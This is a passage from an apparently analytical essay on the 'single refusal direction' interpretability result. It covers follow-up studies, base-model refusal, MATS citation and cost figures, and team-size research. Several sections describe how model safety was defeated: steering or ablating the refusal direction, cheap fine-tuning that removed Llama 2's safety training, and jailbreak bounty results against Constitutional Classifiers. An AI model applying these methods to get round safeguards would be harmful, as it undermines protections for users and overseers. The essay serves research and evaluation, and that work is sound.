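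When the original reasoning is left in place, the model processes its own argument for refusing at every step of the answer. Removing that text raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so the text had counteracted the steering. The last row shows that text can also increase compliance. When the researchers changed only the text and left the activations alone, the model complied with almost half the requests.

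These results count against the storage claim for this model, because part of what determines the refusal is in the written reasoning. The control claim still holds when the researchers steer from the beginning and let the model write its own reasoning. One direction then reverses 94% of refusals, apparently by changing the reasoning as well as the answer. That direction is not enough when they hold the reasoning fixed.

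Yang and colleagues contrast the 39% with the much higher success rates for ordinary chat models. That comparison is not quite fair, because they subtracted a vector, a method Arditi had already found less reliable than ablation. Comparing the rows with each other is more informative, because all the steered runs use subtraction.

The team noticed that the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out, but didn't test whether those objections caused the difference. Copied reasoning might also help because it already contains part of the harmful answer. The study covers only one model, which has 8 billion parameters.

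### Whether fine-tuning creates the direction

If a model has several refusal directions, they may have formed at different stages of training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), also advised by Nanda, looked for refusal in models that had not yet had any chat training. Three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

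In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction increased refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. The 2024 paper had shown only that the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in base models. These interventions are much better evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

Commenters questioned whether these were really base models, since developers now often filter pretraining data or add synthetic text, and text from the web may include ChatGPT's refusals. Kissane and colleagues had therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt sentences. A later check in the comments found that Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13%. So contamination isn't the only source of refusals, though it may explain why those of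 newer base models sound so much like a chatbot's.

The single-direction account did not hold for LLaMA 1. Ablating the direction did not stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built from LLaMA 1, ablation worked with a direction computed from Vicuna but not with one computed from the base model. Adding the base model's direction often produced what the team called "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Joad and colleagues later got similar replies from Gemma with their directions for incomplete and unsupported requests.

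*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) also found that refusal directions differ between base and chat models, and that the base model's direction has limited effect in the chat model. A direction for truthfulness, however, was nearly the same in both and transferred well. The refusal finding is compatible with the results for Qwen and Gemma, where Kissane and colleagues mainly tested transfer the other way, from chat model to base model. A chat model's refusal direction could combine a signal the base model already uses with something fine-tuning added.

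The evidence suggests that fine-tuning sometimes strengthens an existing refusal direction and sometimes adds a new one. If it adds one without erasing the old one, the chat model would have at least two. However, the evidence covers few models, and base models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

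## 2024 to 2026: what the result shows about mentored programs and team size

The later tests narrowed the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, but they also show that many researchers thought the claim was worth testing. It is less clear how much credit the program behind the paper deserves, or whether other small teams could expect to do as well.

### How much influence the paper has had

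Nanda says the paper by Arditi and colleagues has more than 400 citations, but he doesn't name the index he used, and counts differ because some indexes include preprints and theses that others leave out. Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, put it 15th in its March 2026 list of the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2024, which accepted about 4,000 papers. Paper Digest doesn't explain on its certificate how it measures influence.

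Citation counts treat every mention alike. Yu and colleagues built a training method on the refusal direction, and their paper counts the same as one that names the result once in a list of examples. In 1980, Smith, an information retrieval researcher, studied documents that cited Vannevar Bush's 1945 essay "As We May Think" and found that many mentioned it only in passing. The same is probably true of many papers that cite the refusal direction result.

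Some citations may credit the team with other researchers' work. Nanda often meets people who think the paper introduced steering vectors, which others had published in 2023. He says the team "accidentally claimed some credit" for the broader finding that concepts are often single directions.

Nanda, who supervised the paper, also reports that for a while it was a common answer when he asked people what had got them into mechanistic interpretability. He leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, according to MATS, has worked with about 60 of its scholars, so he meets many newcomers. But people who seek him out are more likely than others to have read his papers, and he gives no numbers. His statement that the paper inspired research within all the frontier labs is also hard to check, since he can observe only one of them directly. Published work supports it for Meta, where Yu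 was an intern.

Even if Nanda is right about recruitment, the recruitment isn't clearly a benefit. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, partly because people find the idea of understanding alien minds romantic. He also thought that AI safety as a whole had far too few people. The paper helped if it drew people in from outside AI safety, but perhaps not if it drew them away from more neglected safety work.

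### The paper's share of MATS's output

In 2025, MATS told applicants that its researchers had coauthored more than 115 papers, with over 5,200 citations. It now counts more than 220 papers and over 19,000 citations. Nanda's figure of 400 citations for the refusal paper would be 7.7% of the first citation total and 2.1% of the second. He gave that figure after he turned to pragmatic interpretability, so it probably dates from between the two totals, and the paper's true share probably lies between the two percentages.

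The number of papers less than doubled between those totals, while citations more than tripled. Older papers gain citations every year, which explains some of the growth. MATS may also have started counting papers it had previously left out.

Many of the papers MATS counts as its output have authors from outside the program. Its *Summer 2023* list includes *Representation Engineering*, whose authors accused the refusal team of repeating their work. Two of the paper's 21 authors were fellows, so MATS counts the papers on both sides of that dispute as its own. The list also includes the paper that introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. MATS names one of that paper's 57 authors as a fellow.

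One crude correction is to divide each paper's citations equally among its authors and credit MATS with only the fellows' shares. For the refusal paper, the calculation below counts the two fellows MATS lists, Arditi and Syed, and uses Nanda's minimum of 400 citations.

| Paper | Citations | Fellows among the authors | Fellows' part of the citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1,062 | 1 of 5 | 212 |
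| *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues) | 924 | 2 of 21 | 88 |
| Refusal paper (Arditi and colleagues) | 400 | 2 of 7 | 114 |
| WMDP | 390 | 1 of 57 | 7 |

Dividing credit equally is unfair to people who did most of the work, and Arditi did much more than a seventh of the work on the refusal paper. Still, that paper is a much better example of the program's own research than WMDP, although the two have similar citation counts.

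### Judging a program by its best paper

Citations are also spread unevenly. Thirteen of the papers that MATS lists for summer 2023 have between 6 and 1,062 citations each, with an average of 247 and a median of 123. The top two papers account for 62% of the total, and without them the average falls to 112.

Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough to dominate the total. A simple model has the chance that a paper gets more than *x* citations fall off as

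P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*α*,

where *m* is the smallest count in the tail and *α* sets how quickly large counts become rare. Among *n* papers, the most cited one typically lies near the point that we would expect only one paper to exceed, so *n*(*m*/*x*)^*α* = 1. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *m* · *n*^(1/*α*).

If *α* is 2, which is plausible for citations, publishing four times as many papers would double the expected citations of a program's most-cited paper, even if the quality of its work stayed the same. Going from 115 papers to 220 would raise the expected maximum by about 38%. A program's best result therefore depends partly on how many projects it has run. To judge the program, we need the cost and results of all its projects.

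The h-index is less sensitive to a single success. A program's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. MATS reports an index of 59, up from 32 in 2025. The refusal paper counts the same toward that figure whether it has 60 citations or 600. An index of 59 means MATS has produced dozens of well-cited papers, but a program can also raise its index just by growing.

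The largest successes still matter. MATS's organizers believed that a few applicants would have far more impact than the rest, and that most of the program's value would come from finding and developing the most promising ones. If they are right, a program that produces many minor papers and a few important ones may be working as it should, but pointing to one important paper after the fact can't confirm this.

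It is also hard to predict where such results will come from. Some form of interpretability featured in 52% of the talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 program. MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to shift towards evaluations, scalable oversight (ways of supervising models more capable than their supervisors) and control research. The refusal paper, published a few months later, came from the area that MATS planned to reduce. The plan could still have been right, since a portfolio can contain too many projects of one kind even if that kind occasionally does very well.

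### What the surveys can show

Mentors in that cohort evaluated 56 scholars and thought 43 of them (77%) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. They thought 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and nine could found a new safety research organization. MATS's report on the cohort includes no follow-up on these forecasts. Mentors also had a reason to be generous, because the program used their endorsements in deciding who could stay for the extension. They tended to rate scholars more highly than the scholars rated themselves.

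Scholars also rated the program highly, giving an average of 9.2 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. Mentorship was the most valuable part for 38% of them, and half of the rest named the other members of the cohort. A program that matched scholars with mentors by video call but never brought the scholars together might therefore lose much of what they valued.

The average rating for mentorship was 8.1, but individual comments varied a lot. One scholar thought their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on direction. Another described weekly meetings of 20 to 30 minutes in the last few weeks, mostly spent giving updates, with "almost no help" between them.

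None of this measures the program's effect. Scholars know how satisfied they are, but they can only guess how they would have done without MATS. They may also credit the program with progress that ten weeks of full-time work would have produced anywhere. A fair test needs a comparison group. For example, researchers could compare what applicants who narrowly got in and applicants who narrowly missed published over the next three years.

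The employment figures have the same weakness. MATS says 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In 2025 it reported 80% for alumni who had finished before that year. But people who apply to a safety research program already want to work in the field, and over a third of the winter cohort had expected to do alignment research that season even if MATS didn't exist. A figure of about 75% is therefore consistent with the program having either a large or a modest effect.

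Even a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would be complicated, because rejected applicants can benefit from the program too. In one later round, five people whom Nanda didn't take into his research phase found other MATS mentors through his training, and he helped eight to ten write papers from their training projects. In a simple comparison, those papers would count toward the rejected group and make the program look less useful.

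### What a mentor's time costs

Supervision takes time that mentors could spend on their own research. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that supervising another scholar would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would also have left less time for their other scholars.

MATS used mentors' survey answers about the help they got from research managers to calculate that the average mentor valued an hour of their time at $690. The median scholar had about 20 hours of a mentor's time over the ten weeks, which comes to $13,800. The scholar's stipend was $12,000, or $30 an hour for 400 hours. By this rough estimate, the mentor's time cost slightly more than the scholar's, although the program's budget doesn't include the mentor's time.

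This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The hourly value comes only from the small group of mentors who said the managers had saved them time. The 20 hours are the scholars' estimate and probably include some group meetings, where one hour of a mentor's time serves several people. But even at half this estimate, supervision would be a major expense.

Mentors most often said they benefited from helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience and advancing AI safety. Far fewer than expected said the program had advanced their own research agenda. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped to achieve more than ten weeks allowed. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, 16 of the 20 mentors were new. One mentor thought the mentoring experience had been worth more than the research the project produced, and expected to take on more students as a result.

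Nanda argues that good supervision can help new researchers a lot while taking little of the supervisor's time. The skills they lack, such as choosing a problem, designing a decisive experiment and knowing when to give up on an idea, take years to learn, he says, but a supervisor can quickly apply them on someone else's behalf. He now meets each pair of scholars for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over a 12-week program, and also exchanges messages with them. He told applicants in 2025 that all his recent scholars had published a paper as joint first authors at a leading conference. That record is impressive, though he had already chosen these scholars from a much larger pool based on research they had done for him.

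Mentors in the program may now have a lighter load. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, compared with about three in the winter of the refusal project. Some of the new mentors share projects, so the ratio doesn't mean that every fellow has a mentor nearly to themselves. Direct costs have risen. Each fellow now gets $1,250 a week to live on and up to $2,000 a week for computing, or up to $39,000 over 12 weeks, before housing, meals, offices and staff.

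### Where the scholars went

Arditi has continued to study what happens inside models. His 2025 papers include one with Obeso, Nanda and others on detecting invented names and facts while a model writes, and one on manipulating reasoning models through their internal representations. He also worked on *Persona Vectors*. In December 2025 he coauthored *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, on new ways to corrupt language models. MATS credits that paper to two other fellows, Jorio Cocola and Dylan Feng, so Arditi was publishing with a newer group of participants within two years of his own time as a scholar.

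Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several groups in SPAR and MATS, according to MATS. Joseph Bloom, another of Nanda's scholars that winter, now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

These careers are good outcomes for the program, but they don't show what a typical participant can expect. MATS chooses which alumni to feature on its website, and a successful paper leads to career opportunities that an unsuccessful project doesn't.

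### Whether a small team is enough

The refusal project seems to be a strong argument for small teams. Two of the paper's seven authors ran most of the experiments, using models that anyone can download. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability requires less computing power to get started in than most machine learning research.

Small teams at MATS had already shown that safety training was fragile. In the summer 2023 cohort, Simon Lermen and two coauthors removed the safety training of Llama 2 70B by further fine-tuning, for less than $200. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks. Another team of four, which included Lermen, did the same with a smaller Llama 2 model. MATS lists 173 citations for the first paper and 35 for the second. The refusal team added an account of where the fragility came from.

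However, we know about all these examples because they succeeded. If 20 small teams try equally ambitious projects and one does very well, a reader who sees only that team will overestimate what small teams can do. To estimate their chances, we would need to know how many comparable projects ended with a circuit that nobody could interpret or an uncited forum post. The refusal project nearly ended this way before it changed course.

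The small team also relied on other people's work. Meta, Google, Alibaba and 01.AI had trained the 13 models. Other researchers had assembled the harmful prompts and trained the classifiers that scored the replies. Zou and Hendrycks, who complained about the lack of credit, helped develop HarmBench, one of the benchmarks in the paper. Without this work, two people couldn't have tested the idea on 13 models in a few months.

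Some interpretability research takes a lot of computation. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used over 20% of the computation it took to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (over 22 million gigabytes) of activations, to build a set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The refusal team was lucky that its question had an answer simple enough to find by subtracting one average from another. A small team that needed a new set of sparse autoencoders on that scale would have had to wait for a larger group to build them.

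### What studies of team size add

A single paper can't settle whether small teams do a different kind of research, but data on many papers might. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by whether later work cited it alone or together with the sources it had built on. The score is

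*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*),

where *i* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that the paper has replaced its sources for later researchers, which Wu and colleagues call disruption. A score near −1 means that researchers cite it alongside those sources, as an addition to them.

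Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew, dropping by an average of 70 percentiles between one author and 50. Differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of the drop. Most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so a preference among original thinkers for working alone can't fully explain it. The researchers concluded that science needs both small and large teams, since large ones tended to develop ideas that small ones had introduced.

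Critics have mainly attacked the score, which tends to be lower for papers with longer reference lists. Suppose 100 later works fall into the three groups as 50, 30 and 20, which gives *D* = 0.2. If the same paper had more references, and 20 of the first 50 works cited one of them, the counts would become 30, 50 and 20 and *D* would fall to −0.2, even with no other change. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), took this effect into account and found a very small relationship between team size and disruption, which turned positive at about eight authors.

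The refusal paper isn't a very good example of disruptive work by a small team. Nobody seems to have published its disruption score, but it is probably low, because researchers who use the refusal direction often also cite earlier work on steering or *Representation Engineering*. Wu and colleagues found that small teams tended to draw on older, less popular ideas and to wait longer for recognition. The refusal team drew on ideas that were about a year old, and other researchers took up its result within months. The paper is closer to what Wu and colleagues describe as development, done unusually fast by a few people.

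### Finding a weakness and repairing it

A team can show that safety training is fragile by finding one method that reliably defeats it, but to show that a defence works, it must rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet. Small teams have proposed many defences, including Yu's team of four and Muhamed's team of three, but testing them was harder than proposing them. When other researchers tried Yu's defence on new models, plain ablation still defeated it on some of them.

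Anthropic put much more effort into testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check a chat model's inputs and outputs. The team wrote a constitution, a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed, had language models generate examples from it, and trained the filters on those examples. The paper has 43 authors. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. This outside testing alone took as much time as seven or eight scholars would spend in a full ten-week MATS research phase.

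The first version of the filters refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run, so the team built a lighter one. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts, the new filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took 23.7% more compute. When Anthropic opened a version to the public in February 2025, 339 people tried to jailbreak it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge within a week, one with a universal jailbreak.

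The comparison with the refusal project has limits. A long author list partly reflects a company's customs about credit, and the 183 testers weren't employees, so a small team with enough prize money could have recruited them too. The filters also protect a model only while a company hosts it, so they don't fix the weakness that Arditi and colleagues exposed in open-weight models. But the project gives some idea of how much work it takes to be reasonably confident in a defence, and two scholars couldn't have done that much in ten weeks.

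Mentored programs can still contribute to such work through the people they train. *Constitutional Classifiers* has at least two former MATS fellows as authors, Meg Tong and Hoagy Cunningham, both from the summer 2023 cohort. MATS lists them on earlier papers from that cohort about situational awareness and sparse autoencoders. Cunningham's paper from that summer had five authors.
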